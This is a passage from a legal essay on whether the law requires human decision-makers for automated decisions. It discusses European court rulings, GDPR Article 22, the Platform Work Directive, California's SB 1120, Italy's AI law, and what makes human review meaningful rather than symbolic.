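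Courts have continued to develop the doctrine. According to Sforna (2023), in *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi*, an administrative court in Campania accepted the use of algorithms in 2022 but insisted on human control of the procedure. In judgment 4857 of 2025, quoted in Benelli (2025), *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support a decision left strictly to people. It treated mere support as part of the traditional use of computers to help with office work. The distinction is reasonable for a spreadsheet but risky for a fraud score, because an office that wants to avoid the 2019 conditions now has a reason to call its program "support", even if officials follow the score every time.

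### Software that rewrites its own rules

In 2018 the French parliament amended the country's data protection law to let public offices make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators referred the bill to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews bills before they become law. One of their objections was that offices using self-learning software would apply rules that no public authority had made.

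The Conseil upheld the provision in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, but only after reading it narrowly. Parliament had authorised offices to apply rules and criteria fixed in advance, so the judges found no surrender of the power to make rules. They also relied on safeguards in the bill. An office must explain the main features of the algorithm on request, and if secrecy prevents this, it may not decide by algorithm alone. People can appeal to the office, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

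The judges also inferred from the duty to explain that the office cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the office's control and approval. The office must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to tell a person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case.

The French ruling thus requires a person to control the program's rules but not to read each file. A benefits office could let a program refuse claims on its own, as long as its rules stayed fixed or staff approved every change. The claimant would reach a person only by appealing. A program that revises its own rules could still advise an official, because the limit applies only to decisions made by an algorithm alone.

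Four years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union set a similar limit through different reasoning in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights association had challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about bookings. The directive requires national units to automatically screen these records for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* cites a European Commission assessment, which the judges mentioned, that the automated analysis is wrong about five out of six people it flags.

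The court left the directive in force but limited the powers under it to what is strictly necessary. The directive allows a comparison with "pre-determined" criteria. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the judges held that this word excludes machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to learn why a program had flagged someone, who would then lose the right to an effective judicial remedy.

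The requirement for human review in this case came from the directive, not the judges. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that the directive already required staff to review every positive match individually and "by non-automated means". The court made that duty more demanding by requiring states to set clear and precise rules for the review, with objective criteria that staff can apply. EDRi argues that an analysis with so many false matches is unsuitable for its purpose, and that a manual check does not fix this. The objection has force, because a reviewer who does the job well has to overrule the program five times out of six. Still, objective criteria give an innocent traveller a standard to hold the reviewer to, which UNESCO's "final human determination" does not.

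The French and EU limits on self-revision may matter less than they seem. A developer can retrain a model every few months and have the office approve each new version. Such a model does not obviously revise its own rules, but it may be just as hard to explain as one that does. The reasoning about explanations and remedies would still apply to it.

### What the rulings rest on

None of these three lines of cases derives its rule on automation from dignity. The Italian court relied on data protection law, on the duty to give reasons, and on the principle that a decision must be attributable to the authority that holds the legal power. The French judges relied on the duty to explain, the right to appeal, and the rule that public authorities must not abandon their rule-making power. The Court of Justice applied the rights to privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy,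 along with the text of the directive. The German aircraft judgment rests partly on dignity, but it does not concern automation.

Comparative work suggests that this is a general pattern in administrative law. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares how different countries would treat a hypothetical case of fully automated welfare decisions, and finds that the rights at risk are the right to be heard, the right to adequate reasons and meaningful human oversight. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, finds that human oversight is emerging as a new standard beside the older guarantees of fair procedure, and that officials increasingly exercise their discretion in advance, through the design of the algorithm. A claimant who meets a person only at the end of the process may therefore find that this person has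 little left to decide.

In practice, the claimant should plead that the office gave her no reasons and no hearing, and mention dignity in support. These grounds also have a limit, because in each of the three lines of cases the human being is there to explain, to correct, or to answer for the result. If a machine could explain and correct its decisions well, and the office accepted liability for them, most of the legal argument for requiring a person would disappear, and whether anything remained would be a philosophical question.

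### Is there a right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no general right to a human decision. He considered four possible justifications. First, people might be more accurate than machines overall, which is an empirical question whose answer varies with the task. Second, the person affected might have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons. Third, the state might owe everyone a reasoned decision about their individual case. Finally, machine decisions might harm people outside the case. Huq found that none of these supports a general right, partly because human decision-makers often fall short in the same ways. For example, an official who applies a rule of thumb about single mothers is also generalising, and may be unable to explain that they are doing so.

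Huq proposed a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would address concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination. In the statistical sense, a fraud score is well calibrated if, of all the claims it rates as 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, about 90 per cent are. If the office stops every payment at that score, about one stop in ten affects an honest claimant, even when the score is perfectly calibrated. That claimant needs a way to show that her claim is honest, which calibration alone does not provide. A good appeal would provide it, but Huq's argument leaves open whether a person must hear the appeal.

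The opposing view is that being judged by a person is part of being respected. Ulgen distinguishes two sides of dignity: the status of human beings as agents who can reason and choose, and treatment that does not diminish those capacities. When students could not sit their exams during the pandemic, some exam bodies used algorithms to set grades. Ulgen objects that this reduced individual students to "mere statistics" without human judgement. The Norwegian data protection authority objected on different grounds, giving notice that the International Baccalaureate's grades breached the GDPR's rules on fairness, accuracy and transparency, and asking for the grades to be corrected.

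A student whose algorithmic grade happened to be right has no complaint under the accuracy rule, but on Ulgen's view she still has one, because nobody judged her work. Much of the dispute between Huq and his opponents is about whether such a student has been wronged.

The argument that she has is stronger where the decision amounts to an accusation. Stopping a woman's payment for suspected fraud implies that she has probably lied. An official who reads her explanation and is persuaded by it has treated her as someone whose reasons count, much as the German judges treated the hijackers as people answerable for their choices. If she enters the same explanation into a program, it may change its output without anyone having believed her.

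This argument does not depend on machines being bad at responding to reasons, and a language model can now read her letter and answer it point by point. But it does depend on the official paying attention, and many officials do not. Some claimants would rather have a quick answer from a machine than wait three weeks for one from a person who despises them. Respect therefore seems to support a right to insist on a human decision when the state accuses someone or takes away something important. It gives little support to requiring a person to work out everyone's heating allowance. The French arrangement, with a human decision on appeal, comes fairly close to this, although it puts the burden of appealing on people who may be about to lose their homes.

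### Is the line between human and machine real?

Huq and Ulgen both assume that one can tell a human decision from a machine's. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Krištofík, 2026) disputes this. The EU's expert group defined its approach by the "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings. Krištofík argues that this sets people against machines and assumes a self-contained, rational individual who controls the technology from outside it. On this view, human oversight is more than a technical requirement because it presupposes a person capable of meaningful control, and opaque systems make that doubtful. He cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group, who called the human-centred approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

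Krištofík's critique draws on posthumanism, which questions whether the human individual should be the standard for judging everything else. He asks who is meant by "the human" in law. In debates on autonomous weapons, he notes, "meaningful human control" concerns the operator, while the people living under the drones are overlooked. Similarly, a rule that a benefits official must sign each refusal concerns the official and can overlook the person refused. Krištofík also cites research on courts by Gualdi and Cordella, which found better accountability where judges made AI a full part of their workflow than where they treated it as an outside tool.

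Krištofík is right that the line is blurred in practice. If a program shows an official a red flag before she opens a file, it influences her judgement, and a law that only requires a human to decide will miss this. But he overstates the EU's position when he calls the oversight in the AI Act absolute, since Article 14 requires it only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. His alternative is also hard to use in court. It builds on Floridi's information ethics, which gives every "informational subject" an equal and inherent value, with no ranking fixed in advance. Krištofík says that he wants to protect human values more fully, not abandon them. Yet when a claimant's interests conflict with the smooth running of a database, a judge needs a reason to put the claimant first, and the moral status that he criticises provides one.

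The law can also usefully distinguish people from machines without a theory of what makes them different. A court can summon an official, ask her what she read and why she refused a claim, and hold her or her employer accountable for the answer. To do this, the court needs to know which person had the power to decide otherwise and whether she had the means to use it.

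## Which decisions must a person take?

The most direct way to make human determination binding is for a legislature to name a decision and reserve it for a human being. Lawmakers have already done this for some decisions about work, medicine, justice and policing. Their rules use similar words, but the consequences for an organisation that ignores them vary greatly.

### Ending a worker's account

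Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign work, set pay and dismiss people. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes workers who can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their account. Under Article 10(5) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024), a decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or to do anything of "equivalent detriment", "shall be taken by a human being". The duty falls on the platform and protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

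The directive also sets out most of the procedures and remedies that UNESCO's text lacks. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of taking it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. These deadlines can conflict, because a worker who asks for a review ten days after the decision may not get an answer until day 24, ten days after the correction was due. Courts must be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Data protection authorities enforce the rule as far as it concerns data protection, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

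Article 10(5) does not require the human being who ends an account to have competence, training or authority, although the staff who oversee the platform's software and the contact person who explains decisions to workers must have all three. Much therefore depends on what courts accept as real involvement.

A directive also does not bind a platform by itself. It instructs member states to legislate, and under settled EU case law a worker cannot enforce it against a private company until they do. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that only four states met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, identified them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published work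 plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had enacted parts of the directive.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take a late state to court and seek a fine, but the fine would not restore a Berlin courier's account. She would have to rely on the GDPR's older and narrower rule against decisions based solely on automated processing, or perhaps sue the German state for its delay.

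Many German couriers work for subcontractors of the delivery platforms, which creates a further difficulty. The platform can say that the subcontractor dismissed the courier, and the subcontractor can say that the platform closed the account. The directive requires states to give such workers the same protection. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's regional governments, would prefer to make platforms employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support this proposal in *Employees without Employers* (2026). They are right that a reserved decision is easier to enforce when only one company could have taken it.

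### Choosing and refusing treatment

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an AI tool or algorithm used for this check "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The law applies to health plans and disability insurers, including those that pay another company to do the reviews.

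California law already provided that "no individual" other than such a professional could refuse care for lack of medical necessity. An insurer could have argued that this rule did not apply to a program, because a program is not an individual, but SB 1120 removes that argument.

The law has been in effect since 1 January 2025, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*. The state's health plan regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. When a plan refuses treatment in writing, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This helps with proof, because the doctor can call and ask what the reviewer read. Enforcement does less for the patient, since the penalties go into a state fund and her own first step is to file a grievance with the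 plan that refused her.

Supporters of the bill, quoted by the California State Senate, argued that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history, and the president of the state's medical association praised the "expertise and compassion" of a trained physician. That description fits the treating doctor better than the insurer's doctor, who has probably never met the patient. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes the legal requirement more soberly, as an individual determination for each member of a plan.

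Italy has a broader rule with much weaker enforcement. Law 132 of 2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) treats AI as a support for prevention, diagnosis, care and the choice of therapy. Article 7(5) leaves the decision "always" to the medical profession. This covers approvals as well as refusals, and treatment as well as payment, so it comes close to turning UNESCO's paragraph on medicine into statute. But it sets no deadline, requires no record of who decided, and has no penalty of its own. A patient would have to rely on the ordinary law of medical negligence, which helps only if the treatment harmed her.

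### Judges and officials

Under Article 15 of the same Italian law, every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the measures a court adopts is "always reserved to the magistrate", in Maglione's English translation of the bill in *Technology and the future*. The Italian word for magistrate covers prosecutors as well as judges, and JD Supra's *AI Watch* names both in its summary. Article 14, on public bodies, leaves the official solely responsible for a decision.

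These provisions have been in force since 10 October 2025. The law also creates new criminal offences involving AI, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* notes, but Articles 14 and 15 name no sanction. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so a software company could cite that article against anyone who said that Article 15 required changes to its product. The most plausible way to reconcile the provisions is to read Articles 14 and 15 as allocating power within the state and leaving developers' duties to the EU.

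On that reading, a higher court could set aside a decision made in breach of the rule, as is usual in public law. For the claimant in the benefits office, having the refusal annulled would help more than a fine on the office. But she must first discover that no person decided her case. Article 14 helps her somewhat by requiring public bodies to let people know how their AI works and to keep its use traceable. They must do this with their existing staff and money, so the records may be poor.

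### Two people for one match

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This applies, for example, to a system that compares faces on a station's cameras with a watch list. The developer must design the system and its instructions so that this verification happens. The Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

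How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each misses one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one false match in 25. But if both see the same high confidence score on the same screen, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check may add very little. The reviewers also confirm only who somebody is. Article 14(5) does not address the separate decision of whether to stop or arrest that person.

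Under a large exception, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that it is disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match is most likely to lead to detention. The second-check rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for this category of high-risk system until December 2027 at the latest.

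### Life and death

UNESCO's member states were firmest about decisions of life and death, yet binding rules on those decisions are the sparsest. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

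A statement of policy in a statute carries more weight than a sentence in a communiqué, but a court can enforce neither, and no injured person could plausibly sue. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. This sanction was more practical because Congress controls spending and auditors can check it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

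States have not yet agreed on a rule for conventional weapons. The United Nations uses a definition of autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on them. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 states that belong to the underlying convention put off deciding whether the text will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

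The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a mandate that most would accept. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of governments that favour such an instrument or are open to one. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on formal negotiations to Russia alone. The Swiss diplomat who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Both reactions are reasonable, since after more than ten years of talks the states agreed to write a rule but did not agree to make it binding.

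### A list or a general test

The laws on work and medicine name particular decisions. UNESCO's paragraph 26 instead applies a general test of whether the impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse. The table applies both methods to the same decisions, taking its closed list from the Platform Work Directive, SB 1120 and Article 14(5).

| Decision | Closed list | Test of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
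| Ending a courier's account | Covered by name | Doubtful, since the platform can restore the account and pay lost earnings |
| Refusing to pay for an urgent operation | Covered in California | Covered |
| Refusing to pay for a cheap skin cream | Covered in California | Not covered |
| Prescribing a drug with dangerous side effects | Not covered, since SB 1120 concerns insurers' reviews | Covered if the harm could be lasting |
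| Stopping a family's housing benefit | Not covered | Disputed, because money is repayable but a lost flat may not be |
| Deleting the only copy of someone's asylum file | Not covered | Covered |

A closed list makes clear which decisions a person must take. A developer can read it before designing the product, a regulator can check compliance without arguing about consequences, and a worker can see whether it covers her case. But lawmakers can include only the decisions they have thought of or been lobbied about. A list might therefore require a human decision about a courier's account but not about a family's rent, though no principle justifies the difference.

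A general test can cover decisions that nobody foresaw, and it depends on how severe the harm is. It is much harder to apply at the moment of decision, because reversibility depends on the person affected. Three weeks without housing benefit may only inconvenience a claimant with savings, but may lead to eviction for one without. Somebody also has to translate the test into categories beforehand, so that software handling thousands of claims a day can send the right ones to a person. In practice, a general test therefore still produces a list, which the deployer or its software supplier writes, probably in a configuration file that claimants never see.

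The EU's drafters combined the methods in their rules for platform workers. They named the obvious decisions and added "any other decision of equivalent detriment". If an app leaves a courier's account open but stops offering her jobs, she earns nothing, and her lawyer can use that phrase to argue that the effect is equivalent to suspension. A court can decide what is equivalent by comparing the case with suspension and termination, which is easier than deciding in the abstract what is difficult to reverse. This looks like the best available technique, although it covers only the field for which the legislature wrote the list.

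### Narrowing the options first

An organisation can comply with a law that reserves a decision for a person and still let software determine most of the outcome, by having the software act first. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job and a program passes five to the manager. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the program has already eliminated the other 995 applicants. A law that reserved only "the decision to hire" would not protect them.

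The same thing can happen to the claimant in the benefits office. If officials must decide every refusal, the office could still configure its program to mark doubtful claims as "incomplete" and send a standard letter asking for more documents. Many people will give up. The office has refused nobody, so the rule does not apply. SB 1120 addresses this by reserving delays and modifications, as well as denials, for a person. A Californian insurer cannot let its software leave a request pending over doubts about medical need.

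Courts face a subtler version of this problem. Article 15 of the Italian law leaves it to the justice ministry to regulate AI that organises court services and simplifies judicial work. That could include a program that summarises a 900-page file. If the summary omits a witness who contradicts the main account, the judge can assess the evidence honestly and still get it wrong. Article 15 reserves the assessment of evidence for the judge, and a party could argue that the program had done part of that assessment. The party would need to see the summary to make that argument.

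Nuclear policy has the most careful wording on this point, perhaps because of experience. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He had no power to launch anything, so a rule that reserved only the launch order for the leadership would have allowed the military to automate his post. The leaders would then have made the decision themselves, but on the basis of a false report. The American formula covers "informing" the president as well as executing the order, so it applies to posts like Petrov's.

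A statute can reach the earlier stage in two ways. It can count a machine's recommendation as part of the decision, as the Platform Work Directive does when it entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that software has "taken or supported". It can also specify what the person must look at. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history, so reading only the program's conclusion is not enough. The second method is stronger because it gives the person information they can use to disagree with the program. It works less well for the 995 job applicants. Requiring a manager to read every application would restore the human decision, but it would also remove most of the reason for buying the program.

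### What a reserved decision costs

Reserving decisions for a person makes them slower and can make them worse. SB 1120 allows insurers five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, while software could answer in seconds. The law can avoid much of this delay by reserving only the decisions that hurt people. On the usual reading of SB 1120, software may approve treatment immediately, and a physician is needed only when the request may be denied.

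Human review can increase the total number of errors while reducing the number of patients wrongly refused treatment. Suppose an insurer's program recommends 100 refusals and is wrong about five. A physician reviews them all, corrects three of the five mistakes, and also approves six treatments that the program was right to refuse. Total errors rise from five to eight, but wrongful refusals fall from five to two. A legislature that cares more about untreated patients than about unnecessary spending can reasonably consider this an improvement. The case for review is weaker if reviewers rarely correct anything, and it would also weaken if software became so reliable that nearly all human corrections were mistakes.

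A state that expected software to become that reliable could hand over a decision in stages. Suppose it lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

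Italy's Article 7(5) would not allow this beyond the first stage, because no doctor makes the later decisions. In terms of UNESCO's three claims, the state would have given up the human decision in each case, but it would have openly chosen to hand over control for a named task and on stated conditions. Few organisations that gradually come to rely on a fraud score have made such a choice.

The thresholds may not be strict enough for every drug. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for a skin cream, because the harm is usually mild and the patient can stop using it. It would be a poor basis for releasing blood thinners, where a serious bleed in one patient in 200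 would be unacceptable.

A legislature could start by reserving all first prescriptions for a physician, then release named drugs from that rule one at a time. The more harm a mistake with a drug could do, the more supervised cases would be required before its release. The company would have to show that its system is safe for each drug, and a bad result would put that drug back on the reserved list.

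## When does a person's involvement count as a decision?

A law that reserves a decision for a person must also settle how much that person has to do. European courts have mostly considered this question under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" and from which Italian judges derived the principle of non-exclusivity. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person affected, EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person affected can give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

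The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a loophole. If an official signs each letter stopping housing benefit, the office can argue that a person took part, so Article 22 does not apply. The claimant may then be worse off than under full automation, because the signature does not improve the decision but may remove her right to a proper human review. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by a London barristers' chambers, describes the "solely" qualification as a long-standing concern.

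The EU's data protection authorities tried to close the loophole with guidelines, last revised in 2018. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that under these guidelines a symbolic intervention does not count, and whoever intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidelines do not bind judges, so the loophole stayed open until courts began to look at what reviewers actually did.

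### The reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, software first searched for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that also required them to examine other facts. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that the two had to agree. The procedure appeared serious as written, and the lower court had accepted it.

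The appeal judges asked what the two employees had done. Uber replied that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (ruling quoted in Fountain Court, 2023; a barrister at these chambers advised the drivers' lawyer). In three of the four cases, Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the driver. It held that those three decisions were solely automated. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

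The court expected the company to produce the evidence, which matters because a driver in London cannot know how long somebody in Kraków looked at a file. The interview is a less reliable sign of a real decision, because one employee might study a driver's trip records for an hour without calling, while another might call, listen and close the account as planned. The ruling also casts some doubt on the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a face match, since Uber's two reviewers also had to agree.

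The drivers only partly won their claim for explanations. The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. It required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. But it limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a person's final decision, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. The objection is sound, because limiting the right this way gives companies a second reason to add a human reviewer. The final AI Act, unlike the draft Metikoš examined, includes a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems.

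In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, lists temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings, all with a "complete absence of human intervention". Because Uber had no reviewer, the Dutch authority did not have to judge the quality of anyone's review, which made the violation easier to prove than if a reviewer had been present but done nothing.

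### When the score is the decision

Eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the loophole in a different way. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data the agency held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

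In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and it found the second condition met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. For the third, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. So if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

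This reasoning makes the bank's clerk largely irrelevant. The Amsterdam judges found no sign that the reviewers had done anything, whereas the CJEU placed the decision before any reviewer was involved. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can infringe it even if nobody has objected. The ruling did not settle OQ's case, since the German court still had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring with adequate safeguards.

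The judgment does not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. The German court found that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases", so a bank that follows only 70 per cent of low scores could argue that its clerks decide. A clerk may also agree with a score without deferring to it. If most low-scoring applicants have recently gone bankrupt, a careful clerk would refuse them without seeing any score.

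It is also unclear whether the reasoning applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it, as the benefits office does. OQ's problem of two companies each unable to explain the result would not arise there, but the office could still evade the rule by describing its program as mere preparation. A court in The Hague came close to the question in 2020, when it reviewed SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, recounts that the judges found that a risk report significantly affected the person's private life. They ruled against SyRI on privacy grounds and left Article 22 undecided. Since SCHUFA, the claimant can argue that a red flag is itself the decision if it nearly always leads officials to stop a payment, but she would need the office's own figures to prove how often that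 happens.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, recommends a similar approach. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the decisions but often followed the rating. The EDPS says the paper is not a legal interpretation, so the claimant could not rely on it as law.

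### Two revisions of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list when an organisation may take solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The three grounds would stay the same, but the contract ground would apply even if a person could have taken the decision. A customer could no longer argue that a lender does not need to automate its refusals because a clerk could handle them. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to become law. It would not define "solely", so disputes like Uber's would continue.

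The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

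Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement qualify. A future minister could therefore reopen the loophole for a whole industry by declaring that a quick sign-off is enough.

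### What a reviewer must have

The UK regulator interpreted "meaningful" before the Act, in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers must not apply a recommendation routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they must weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors. If they regularly agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

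California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in binding rules, which businesses must follow by January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in fields such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise it must generally give people notice and either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a human. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially "facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many fraud scores. With that word dropped, the definition of human involvement now largely determines whether the rules apply.

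In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). In its view, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee's report is a recommendation to the government and is not binding.

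These texts share several conditions, though none of them contains the full set.

| Condition | EU guidelines | UK regulator's basic test | California's rules | Joint Committee, with Crick's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All relevant data | All available data and other factors | The output and other relevant information | Sufficiently informed |
| Competence | Required | Required | Must know how to interpret the output | Only as part of being informed |
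| Authority | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation | To make or change the decision | Added by Crick |
| Independence | Not named | No routine agreement | Not named | Required |
| Time | Not named | Not named | Not named | Added by Crick |

The texts agree most on authority, but an organisation can grant it formally and withhold it in practice. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even staff with formal authority may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. In the benefits office, an official who pays a flagged claim that proves fraudulent has made the mistake under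 her own name, whereas she can blame the program if she stops an honest claim.

Independence is harder to define. Taken strictly, the committee's wording might exclude any official who sees the fraud score before reading the file. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment separately and then compare it with the machine's from people who use the machine to form it, such as a surgeon who sees structures beneath the patient's tissue through a digital overlay. The surgeon could not reach the same judgment without the system, but is not merely approving its output. Independence must therefore allow for some influence. It would be more workable to require that reviewers have some information the software has not filtered, and that their employer not punish them for disagreeing.

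The other conditions can be useless if the person has too little time. A doctor with access to every record and full power to approve a treatment cannot use either with only one second to decide.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

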